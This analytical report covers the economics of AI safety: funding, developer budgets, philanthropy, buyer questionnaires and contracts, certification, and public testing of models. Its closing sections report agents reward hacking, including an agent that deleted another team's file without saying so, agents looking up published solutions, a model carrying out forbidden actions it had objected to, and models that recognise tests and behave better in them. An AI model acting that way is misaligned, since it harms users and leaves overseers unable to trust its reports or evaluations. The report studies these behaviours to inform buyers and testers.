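Compliance spending follows the law more closely than it follows AI use. Outside AI, for example, laws that require websites to check users' ages have made identity and age checks the third-largest category of investment in safety tech, according to Paladin Capital Group's survey. Products for managing AI risk have attracted many small investments but little money, and buyers may be waiting to find out what regulators will require.

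Investment in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, is the best evidence that the market can pay for research as well as routine protection. New Market Pitch found no investment in it in 2024, about $100 million in 2025 and $150 million in the first five months of 2026. Investors must think that companies will pay to understand and adjust the models they use. The same techniques might one day help detect a model that is hiding dangerous intentions, in which case customers would have funded that protection unintentionally.

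Whether safety funding grows as AI is deployed depends on how closely customers' problems resemble the dangerous ones. Goodfire's investors want a return, so the company has to put its best people on work that sells. Few customers today would pay for a study of whether a future model might resist being shut down, however important the answer is.

Start-ups that sell only guardrails (software that blocks a model's unsafe inputs or outputs) have nearly stopped attracting investment. They raised about $51 million in 2024, $21 million in 2025 and nothing in the first five months of 2026. Customers probably still want guardrails, but larger products for monitoring and managing AI now include them, so spending on guardrails no longer shows up in the statistics.

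### What developers spend

AI developers rarely publish their safety budgets, so the most important figures are mostly missing. Developers could easily outspend everyone else on safety. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. One per cent of that would be $8 billion, nearly 13 times what safety start-ups raised in 2025. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic had $131 billion in cash on hand before it listed its shares.

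Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that developers report how they divide their computing power, and includes a rare snapshot of how Anthropic divides its own. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

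The figure covers one week at one company, so it doesn't show whether the share is rising. A large training run that week would have lowered safety's share. The figure also covers only research and development and presumably leaves out the safety filters that run whenever a customer uses Claude.

Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model. A team studying a model's internal workings may spend more on salaries than on chips, so safety research could use 6% of the computing power but a larger share of the staff. The 6% figure could also overstate the work done on safety, since a company can label ordinary reliability work as safety research.

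Still, 6% is a useful starting point, and it is close to the 5% that Gan assumed when modelling a race between three developers. Computing power may also become a better measure as AI does more of the research. By August 2026 Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. If a similar change happens in safety research, a developer that wants more safety research will need more chips and relatively fewer people.

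### Donors and the price of AI shares

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests, depends largely on funding from Coefficient Giving, a foundation previously called Open Philanthropy. An earlier grant from Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7 million a year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a later grant of $36 million. If Redwood had to find customers, the main ones would be the few companies that build the most advanced models.

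In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. OpenAI may have paid for the investigation, but a donor had already paid to build Redwood's team. A company with yearly revenue of more than $40 billion could have funded such a team many times over, but each developer can wait for somebody else to do it. People might also not trust a permanent critic that OpenAI funded.

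Coefficient Giving also granted $28.7 million over three years to FAR.AI, another nonprofit that researches AI safety, in September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. That year the foundation announced $40 million for technical safety research across 21 areas, an average of less than $2 million each, according to Longterm Wiki. Governments contribute too, but the British fund for new ways to check highly capable AI is £11 million, less than half of Redwood's latest grant.

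These sums matter a great deal to the organisations that receive them, and relying on one foundation is risky. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Redwood couldn't easily replace the money by raising its prices.

Much more money may be on the way. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both list their shares. Until they list, their founders and employees may be rich on paper but have trouble turning their shares into grants.

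Anthropic met its half of that condition in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company plans to dedicate 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, to a public benefit fund. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so charities don't expect the money immediately.

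Only part of the money will go to AI safety. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI safety among its main causes. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, expects the movement to benefit enormously. But its causes also include global health and animal welfare, and donors may have other plans for the money.

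Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that leading AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $370 million a year, about as much as investors put into safety start-ups in 2024. At 5% it would receive $1.85 billion, and might have more trouble finding qualified people than money.

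The founders' donations would indirectly make safety funding grow as companies deploy AI. More customers mean higher profits and a higher share price, which makes the donations larger. But customers wouldn't be choosing to pay for safety research. The growth in funding would depend on a small number of rich people keeping their promises and continuing to worry about the risks of the technology that made them rich.

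It would also be fragile. If Anthropic's share price halved, the combined value of the two pledges would fall from about $187 billion to $93 billion. Effective altruists suffered a similar loss in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder was one of the movement's largest donors, and Dina describes the movement as still recovering.

A serious AI accident might convince people that more safety research is needed and, at the same time, wipe out much of the wealth that was supposed to fund it. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI developers increasingly depends on those developers' valuations. This dependence also creates a conflict of interest, because a donor who still holds Anthropic shares could lose money if a grantee found something alarming about Claude. Foundations can reduce both problems by selling their shares early and diversifying, though founders may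 be reluctant to sell if they expect the price to keep rising.

### The missing data

Better figures could settle much of the disagreement about whether safety funding keeps up with deployment. The most useful figure would be each leading developer's annual spending on safety, including staff, computing power and outside testers, with work that protects customers counted separately from research on severe risks. Repeating Anthropic's 6% estimate every quarter would at least show a trend. The company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to monitor such measurements, which would make it harder to raise the figure by relabelling ordinary work as safety work.

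For start-ups, revenue would be more informative than venture funding, because it measures what customers already pay rather than what investors hope they will pay. It would also help to know how much of that revenue comes from AI developers and how much from businesses like Cebu Pacific, since sales to developers come out of the developers' own unpublished safety budgets. For donors, the most useful figure will be how much money reaches safety researchers once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares.

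## What business buyers ask of AI suppliers

Customers can reward a safeguard only if they ask about it or notice that it is missing. Before a large company buys an AI system, its security staff send the supplier a questionnaire and its lawyers review the contract. These documents are better evidence of what the company wants than its public statements about responsible AI. Most of the questions and terms concern the buyer's own data and legal exposure. Some concern harm to other people, and very few are relevant to catastrophic risks.

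### Questions before the contract

Banks began writing such questions down fairly early. FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) comes from a group through which financial firms share information about security threats. Its contributors included staff at Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Mastercard. A bank that follows the guide works like this:

1. It rates its planned use of AI from 1 to 3 in five areas: the purpose, the links to other business systems, the use of confidential data, the effect on the bank's ability to keep operating, and the potential for exposure.
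2. The highest of the five ratings decides how many questions the supplier gets.
3. The supplier answers questions about privacy, model training and testing, security, subcontractors and legal compliance, among other things.
4. The bank judges the answers itself, because the guide provides no score.

A tool for internal research might need only the basic questions. A chatbot that writes to the bank's customers gets the full list, which adds questions about logs, audits and how long the supplier keeps data. The five ratings mostly measure risk to the bank, so an AI system that could hurt strangers gets the full list only if it also looks risky for the bank.

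American universities share a supplier questionnaire called HECVAT. It has 321 questions, including 69 on privacy and 32 on AI, according to *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide from SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing the questionnaire. Suppliers must say whether users' inputs train the model, whether they can switch off an AI feature quickly, and whether a person approves sensitive actions. They also describe their controls on bias, which protect students as well as the university.

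More than 250 institutions use HECVAT, a questionnaire that colleges and universities use to assess suppliers. The University of Massachusetts system tells suppliers to keep a completed copy ready because it speeds up the contract. A supplier that builds an off switch to satisfy these institutions will probably offer it to its other customers too, so buyers can raise standards beyond their own contracts even if each is only protecting itself.

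The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a list of controls for AI buyers in general. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that the June 2026 version has 247 controls and 320 supplier questions. Thirteen controls, about 5%, are in a new section on protecting the model itself, including from theft. The Alliance also matches its controls to AIUC-1, so a supplier certified under that standard, such as Ada, may be able to reuse some of its evidence.

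According to Tripwire, a security company, some controls on the Cloud Security Alliance's list call for regular assessments of an AI system's ethical and societal effects and for checks on bias. But many questions in the Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) are about procedure, such as whether the supplier reviews its audit policies every year. A supplier could truthfully answer yes while selling a dangerous model. Suppliers usually fill in such forms themselves, and *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines how useful these self-reports are to public bodies buying AI.

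### What each request does

**Limits on training** keep a buyer's secrets out of later versions of the model, which the buyer's competitors may use. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar it from training models on business customers' content. OpenAI promises in its May 2025 services agreement not to do so unless the customer explicitly agrees.

**Security certificates and audit reports** give the buyer an outside opinion of the supplier's security. OpenAI will provide its latest independent audit report once a year on written request. The audits cover its security policies and controls, so they are useful to a company worried about a leak but reveal little about how the model behaves.

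**Access controls** limit what employees and AI agents can do, and **activity logs** let the buyer see afterwards what they did. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a company's administrators can remove users from ChatGPT Enterprise, and may be able to read their content and see logs of their activity. Logs can also help people outside the company. Jake Moffatt needed a screenshot to prove what Air Canada's chatbot had promised, and a passenger without one would depend on the airline to have kept a record and to produce it.

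**Test results** show how well the system does the buyer's job. Many buyers prefer to test it themselves. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying* draws on a survey of nearly 18,000 business buyers across all kinds of products. More than 60% had paid for some form of trial, but only a little over a third planned to move to the full version from the same supplier. A trial puts pressure on suppliers to fix faults that the buyer can see, such as wrong answers about refunds.

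**Incident notice** is a supplier's promise to tell a customer quickly when something has gone wrong, so that the customer can change passwords or warn its own customers. Such promises usually concern leaked data. Anthropic's main terms instead require customers to report promptly if they think someone has broken into their account, and a separate agreement covers Anthropic's duties over personal data. A customer whose data was safe would probably have no contractual right to be told that the model had harmed someone else.

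ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. To be certified, an organisation must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, consider how they could affect individuals and society, and keep checking that its controls work. An outside auditor examines these processes. The standard sets no maximum rate of harmful answers, so two suppliers could both be certified even if one's model were much more dangerous.

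**An indemnity** is a promise to pay if someone sues the other party. Anthropic and OpenAI both indemnify customers against claims that their services infringed intellectual property, such as a copyright. OpenAI withdraws its cover for a model's output if the customer ignored or disabled relevant safety features, which gives the customer a financial reason to leave them on. But neither company's standard indemnity would have helped Air Canada, because Moffatt's claim was about bad advice.

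### Who bears the loss

Anthropic supplies Claude's answers "as is" and makes the customer responsible for deciding whether they need human review. Except for indemnities, it limits its liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If a company pays $50,000 a year and Claude's mistakes cost it $1 million in refunds, it could normally recover at most $50,000, even if an arbitrator found Anthropic at fault, and it couldn't claim lost profits.

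OpenAI's agreement has a similar cap. Up to that cap, a customer can claim profits lost because OpenAI broke its security commitments, but it generally can't claim profits lost because of a false answer. Customers must also cover claims against OpenAI that arise from the applications they build, so if a passenger sued OpenAI over an airline's chatbot, the company that built the chatbot might have to pay.

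These terms give deployers a strong reason to check the model's work. The provider risks losing the customer, but usually little more than a year's fees. That risk may be enough to make the provider fix a fault that annoys many customers, but it is much less likely to make the provider delay a release over a fault that is rare but very expensive.

Published terms are only a starting point for large customers, whose negotiated contracts are mostly private. OpenAI's version of its agreement for American government purchasing, for example, adds a refund for unused fees if it discontinues a service. A bank may well negotiate a higher cap on the provider's liability. That would increase the provider's share of the bank's losses, but people outside the contract would benefit only if the bank had to compensate them first.

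The contract terms that most protect people outside the contract are ones that suppliers impose on buyers. Anthropic's customers must follow its usage policy and answer reasonable questions about what they use Claude for, and Anthropic can suspend them if they break the rules. OpenAI forbids customers to violate other people's rights or bypass its safety measures. Suppliers have their own reasons for these rules, including their reputations, but the rules also give outsiders some protection without buyers having to ask for it.

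The table sorts the buyers' requests by the three kinds of harm from the first section.

| Request | Loss to the buyer | External harm | Harm too large for any firm to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Protects its secrets | Protects its customers' data | No |
| Security certificate | Makes a break-in less likely | Protects its customers' data | A little, if it makes models harder to steal |
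| Access controls | Limit misuse by staff and agents | Protect its customers' data | A little, if they restrict powerful agents |
| Activity logs | Help it trace mistakes | Can help a victim prove a claim | No |
| Test results | Show errors in its own work | Only if the tests look for it | Only if the tests look for it |
| Incident notice | Gives it time to respond | Lets it warn people affected | No |
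| Indemnity | Pays for copyright claims | Compensates copyright owners | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Suggests a well-run supplier | Requires the supplier to consider it | Only if the supplier looks for it |

All eight requests protect the buyer. Most also protect some outsiders, usually the buyer's own customers, who could sue or leave. Only the requests for test results and ISO/IEC 42001 might lead a supplier to look for harm to people with no connection to the buyer, and neither requires the supplier to hold back a dangerous model.

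### What buyers say they want

Surveys of buyers find similar priorities, although most of the sponsors have something to sell. *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025) reports a survey of 876 decision-makers by Futurum, a research firm that advises technology companies. Asked how they choose AI suppliers, 52% named expertise with AI, 51% data handling and privacy, and 45% price. Only 17% named expertise in regulatory compliance. The nine criteria that Futurum published don't include safety for people other than the buyer.

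Futurum's figures don't establish its conclusion that most organisations put expertise ahead of price. The nine percentages add up to 358%, so respondents chose an average of about 3.6 criteria each. Everyone who chose price could also have chosen expertise and still bought the cheapest product.

The Hoffman Agency, which does public relations for technology companies, sponsored a survey of 450 senior technology buyers in Britain, America, France and Germany. Salivio (2026), in *Enterprise AI buyers increase spending but demand proof*, reports what made them more confident in a supplier:

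- 46% chose transparent explanations of how products work.
- 41% chose customer case studies with measurable results.
- 40% chose proof of real use on a large scale.
- 37% chose performance benchmarks.
- 36% chose independent validation.

These answers would reassure a buyer that the product works, which is only partly a matter of safety. A supplier can provide most of this evidence itself. Independent validation came last of the five, which is slightly discouraging for assurance firms, though the gaps are small and a buyer could choose several answers.

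The survey data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* are somewhat more independent. The share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. When asked what influenced their responsible AI practices, 60% of businesses named the EU's data protection law, 36% named the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and 33% named a voluntary risk framework from the American standards agency NIST. The biggest obstacles to adopting these practices were gaps in knowledge (59%), limited budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%).

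Stanford published these figures, but they come from McKinsey, as IAPP's *A view from DC* points out. The consultancy sells advice on AI. The figures also describe what companies do internally, and a company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without requiring it of suppliers. A company may also have a policy that it rarely follows. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, McKinsey rated companies' responsible AI practices at an average of 2.3 out of 4, which means that most were still working the practices into their business.

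Some buyers want features that make safety harder. *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI* (Yen, 2026) surveyed 123 senior executives and managers for a venture firm that invests in business AI. They mainly wanted AI that connects to their existing systems, specialises in their field and acts on its own initiative. Some had given up on tools that weren't "proactive enough". Universities that use HECVAT, by contrast, ask for human approval of sensitive actions. Yen's respondents had almost no tolerance for errors in finance or legal work, so they may want human approval there and less supervision elsewhere.

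### What buyers choose

Companies that say they care about safety may still buy the most capable model. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at very large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). In January 2026, 78% of the companies were using OpenAI's models in production and 44% were using Anthropic's. Anthropic's share had grown the fastest since May 2025. The executives consistently credited its gains in software development and data analysis to rapid improvements in its models' capabilities. About 75% of Anthropic's customers were using its newest models.

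Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so it might prefer not to credit a rival's growth to its reputation for safety. The sample also wasn't random and probably included too many enthusiastic adopters. But the finding agrees with Kahn's earlier account of why businesses bought Claude, and customers' preference for the newest models is hard to explain if they mainly wanted caution.

Safety may still have mattered in these purchases. Suppose a bank rejects any supplier that trains on its data, then picks the remaining supplier whose model writes the best code. If every leading provider promises not to train on customers' data, the promise is necessary for the sale but can't explain why the bank chose one provider over another. The bank would truthfully say in a survey that it chose Claude for its code. Buyers could thus set a minimum standard for the whole market without giving any supplier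 a reason to exceed it. Amodei's race to the top depends on customers also rewarding suppliers that exceed that standard.

In the same survey, 65% of companies preferred established suppliers of AI applications when they had the choice, citing trust, easier integration and simpler procurement. Trust here may mean little more than familiarity. A company that already uses Microsoft's software has reviewed its security and signed its contracts, so adding Microsoft's AI takes less work than approving a start-up. Forrester found that 14 people typically take part in a purchase that includes generative AI, compared with seven for other purchases. A start-up with a safer product has to persuade all of them that the added safety justifies the work of approving a new supplier.

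The Hoffman Agency's survey suggests that doubt about suppliers' claims makes this worse. It found that 78% of respondents said many AI companies make claims that are hard to verify or compare. When that happens, 37% said their company favours larger or more established suppliers and 32% reported extra compliance checks, so a supplier may benefit more from its size than from its safety.

Consumers also express worries more often than they act on them. In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026). More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Among those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for 7%. Many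 users had never tried Claude, so not all of them were choosing against their own judgement.

### Isolating the effect of safety

No published study seems to isolate how much safety affects a company's choice of AI supplier. Zou shows how to do something similar for consumers. Each participant made six choices, each time picking one of two hypothetical plans or neither. The plans varied randomly and independently in price and in whether people would review conversations, whether the company would train on them, and whether answers would include sponsored content, so Zou could estimate the value of each feature. Participants would pay about $11.20 a month to avoid human review but only $2.97 to avoid training. However, these figures measure the value of privacy rather than safety, and participants didn't spend real money.

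*Certification of Open Source Software Compliance* (2026) reports a similar experiment with companies that buy software. The companies preferred suppliers with a certificate for following open-source licence rules. A certificate from an outside auditor had more influence when buyers thought the risk was high, but a supplier's own declaration could be a workable substitute. If AI buyers behave the same way, they may reward a supplier for claiming to be safe whether or not anyone has checked the claim.

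A test for AI safety could ask purchasing teams to choose between invented suppliers that vary at random in price, accuracy, size and existing certificates. It would also need two separate safety results from a trusted tester, one for harm to the buyer and one for harm to outsiders. A standard way to analyse the choices gives each supplier a score:

*V* = *a* × price + *b* × buyer safety + *c* × outsider safety + other features

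The chance that a team picks supplier 1 over supplier 2 is then

e^(*V*₁) / (e^(*V*₁) + e^(*V*₂))

*a* is negative because buyers dislike high prices. Dividing *c* by the absolute value of *a* gives the amount a buyer would pay to protect outsiders.

Suppose the weight on price, *a*, is −0.05 for each extra $1,000 a year, and the weights on safety for the buyer, *b*, and for outsiders, *c*, are 0.5 and 0.1, with each safety result scored 0 (poor) or 1 (good). A buyer would then pay $10,000 a year more for a good result than a poor one on its own safety, and $2,000 more on outsiders' safety. Between two suppliers with equal scores on everything else, 62% of teams would choose the one safer for the buyer, but only 52.5% would choose the one safer for outsiders. To have an 80% chance of detecting the preference for outsiders' safety, a researcher would need about 3,100 such choices, or more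 than 500 teams making six choices each, so a survey of 100 executives would probably be too small.

Purchasing teams might still be more generous in an experiment than with their own budget. An online marketplace for AI models could run a more convincing test by showing a random half of its business customers the result on safety for outsiders, then comparing what the two halves bought. A researcher could also tell some participants in an experiment that the law would make them pay for harm to outsiders. If only those participants paid for the safer supplier, the result would support advocates of liability over people who expect customers to pay for outsiders' safety without it.

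## Whether buyers can tell safer systems from less safe ones

The experiments proposed above would give purchasing teams a safety result from a trusted tester, which real buyers seldom have. A supplier knows far more about its AI agent than the airline or bank that might buy it, and a careless supplier can describe its agent in the same words as a careful one.

### A market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed how this kind of ignorance can drive good products out of a market. His example was used cars, whose sellers know which ones are "lemons" and whose buyers don't, but the argument also applies to AI agents.

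Suppose buyers value a safe agent at 100 and an unsafe one at 60, and a seller has to spend 85 to supply a safe agent and 50 to supply an unsafe one. If buyers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell. Now suppose that half the agents are safe and nobody can tell which. A buyer will offer at most 80, the average value. Safe sellers can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Buyers realise that only unsafe agents remain and cut their offer to 60. Nobody sells a safe agent any more, even though buyers value one at more than it costs. (If at least 62.5% of the agents had been safe, the average value would have been 85 or more and the safe sellers would have stayed.)

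A certificate can bring the safe sellers back, and it doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose it is free and every safe agent passes, but a share *q* of unsafe agents passes too. The average certified agent is then worth

(100 + 60*q*) / (1 + *q*)

Safe sellers need a price of at least 85, so a free certificate works as long as no more than 60% of unsafe agents pass the test (*q* ≤ 0.6). If the certificate costs 5, safe sellers need a price of 90, and no more than a third of unsafe agents can pass. The test also has to be stricter when safe agents are rare. If only a quarter of agents are safe, even a free certificate fails once more than 20% of the unsafe ones pass.

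A fee has the one advantage that it can deter unsafe sellers from applying. Suppose sellers have to pay a fee of 5 whether or not they pass the test, and only one unsafe agent in eight would pass. An unsafe seller would then be paying 5 for a one-in-eight chance of raising its price from 60 to 100, which is worth 5 on average. If the test were any stricter, unsafe sellers would lose money on average by applying, so they wouldn't apply.

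None of this helps if the safeguards protect only people other than the buyer. The buyer would then value both safer and less safe systems at 60, and wouldn't pay 85 for a safer one even if it had a perfect certificate.

### What suppliers leave out

A supplier of safe agents can publish its test results to show buyers that its agents are safe. In theory, its rivals then have to follow. Once the safest suppliers publish, buyers assume that everyone else is worse than average, so the best of the remaining suppliers publish too, and so on until only the worst supplier gains from staying silent. But this works only if buyers can check the published results and suppliers lose nothing by publishing them.

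The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments with more than 600 member organisations, asks AI suppliers to fill in a form called the FactSheet. The form has 23 open-ended questions on subjects such as the system's purpose, training data and performance, and the coalition publishes the answers in a searchable register. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, researchers read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers scored the answers on four topics from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3.

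Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. They wrote much less about how they had built and tested it. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 forms gave no results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy.

The numbers that suppliers did give were hard to use. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but didn't describe the test. Another reported how much time its product saved, which is useful to a city but doesn't measure how often the product makes mistakes. No supplier reported results on a publicly available dataset, so a city couldn't compare two products. Many suppliers left the space for responsible AI blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

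The interviews help explain this. Many suppliers treated the form as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. They also worried that competitors would read their answers, either in the register or through public-records requests. "That's our edge", one said of its methods. Others couldn't answer fully because they had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what had gone into it.

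Suppliers lose something by publishing details, and buyers often can't check them. Some buyers don't want the details, such as a finance specialist in one city who cared only about how the product solved the problem. The coalition's own reviewers mostly check that a form is complete, so a supplier risks very little by giving a vague answer.

The researchers still think the form is useful for starting a conversation. If a supplier writes that it controls bias through human review, the city can ask what those reviews involve. One official said that a supplier had given honest but imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use them as a "gotcha". The researchers advise the coalition not to award its quality certificate based on the forms alone. They want governments to add audits, trials and system tests, and to tell one another how past purchases turned out.

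The scores measure how much suppliers disclosed, so a supplier with an excellent form could still sell a bad product. The 39 forms also come from companies that chose to deal with a group interested in AI governance. Suppliers that never fill in such a form may well disclose less.

### Grading the developers

Public indexes compare the companies that develop the underlying models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how many of 100 kinds of information they disclose, such as details of their training data and computing power. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition revised the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean developers became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the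 image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Disclosure makes a developer easier to check, but a developer with a high score could still have a dangerous model.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies. For the July 2026 edition, as for earlier ones, the institute selected indicators, collected evidence about each company and relied on an independent panel of reviewers. The grades improved a little in the index's first year. In December 2024 the highest was Anthropic's C. A year later Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI that might threaten human survival.

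That last grade concerns harm that few customers ask about, so a purchasing department can learn something from the index that it wouldn't learn by itself. But companies earn their grades mostly for what they write down and publish. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute failed two Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek, while acknowledging that self-governance and information-sharing are less common in Chinese business culture and that China already regulates advanced AI. OpenAI was the only company in that edition that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so after journalists revealed restrictive clauses in it.

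A more detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), contains 780 scores, each for one company on one criterion. It examines the safety frameworks developers publish, which say what dangerous abilities they will test for and how they will respond to the results. The scores cover these written rules, so a company could score well without following them.

Another drawback of grading whole companies is that one developer may sell both a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one.

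### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, a security start-up, tests the models themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, publishes results from 17 sets of tests. One set measures reward hacking, or cheating on a task, for example by fooling an automatic check or achieving the goal in a way the user wouldn't accept. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

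Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios and repeated each variant five times.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
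| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differed almost eightfold between two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a buyer who knows only that an agent runs on a Google model knows very little about how often it will cheat. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, so a bank that approved one version of a model would have to reassess it when its supplier switched to another.

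Small differences in cheating rates are much weaker evidence than large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Gray Swan's confidence interval for that figure is 1.2% to 7.8%. A buyer can be fairly sure that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash on these tasks, but has no good reason to prefer Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol.

The ranking also depends on which danger is measured. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. A company whose agent opens emails from strangers might reasonably worry more about that than about cheating, so no single safety score would suit every buyer.

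Gray Swan tests for some harm to outsiders too. When attackers tried to get help with chemical weapons, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 5.7%. Both figures look low, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts would break through at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.014)^20 ≈ 0.25

for GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 0.69 for Gemini 4 Neon. The true figures could be higher, because Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

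For a buyer, this is much better than a questionnaire. Every model faces the same test, the results are free, and they are available before anyone signs a contract. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. (It isn't the first such tracker. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a platform from Concordia AI that was already following the models of 15 developers in 2025.)

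Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers, so it has some reason not to upset the companies it ranks. It doesn't seem to have spared Nvidia, which is helping it build 12 more sets of tests. Gray Swan reported that attacks on an Nvidia model succeeded 94.3% of the time when attackers had 15 attempts.

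But suppliers of customer-service agents, such as Ada, add their own safeguards to the model, so a good agent built on a mediocre model might be safer than a bad agent built on the best one. The tracker is more useful to Ada, which chooses the model, than to Cebu Pacific, which buys the agent and would need a test of the finished product.

### When the test itself goes wrong

Gray Swan's figures depend on catching agents when they cheat, which isn't easy. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. With ordinary instructions, the models cheated in 37.1% of the exercises they passed, often by looking up a published solution. In earlier audits, NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of its records from a well-known set of hacking exercises, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts.

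These audits covered different models and counted different things, so the gap isn't all error. But NIST warns that its figures show only what its current tool detected. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise treats its cheating rates as minimums, because the AI monitor that reads the institute's records may miss some cases.

Cheating also inflates the results that buyers look at first. The models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A buyer's own trial has the same weakness. It will expose an agent that gives passengers the wrong refund rules, but an agent can pass by making a failed check look like a success.

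Asking an agent about its principles won't help buyers much. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but carried them out anyway. Telling agents not to cheat works better, though not reliably. Kouremetis's strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

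*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses a more promising method. It plants a shortcut in each task, and a program can detect whether the agent takes it, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether the agent was being clever or dishonest. A company could do something similar in its own trial, for example by leaving the answers in a folder that the agent is told not to open. The method catches only the kinds of cheating that the tester thought of.

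A harder difficulty is that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of real jobs and model B in 5%. A recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, while B recognises only 20%. Testers would measure

- 10% × 0.2 = 2% for A,
- 5% × 0.8 = 4% for B.

A buyer who trusted the test would choose the model that is twice as dangerous. Developers take seriously the possibility that a model can recognize a test and change its behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. More realistic tests should help, as should checking the results against records of real use, but outside testers rarely have those records.

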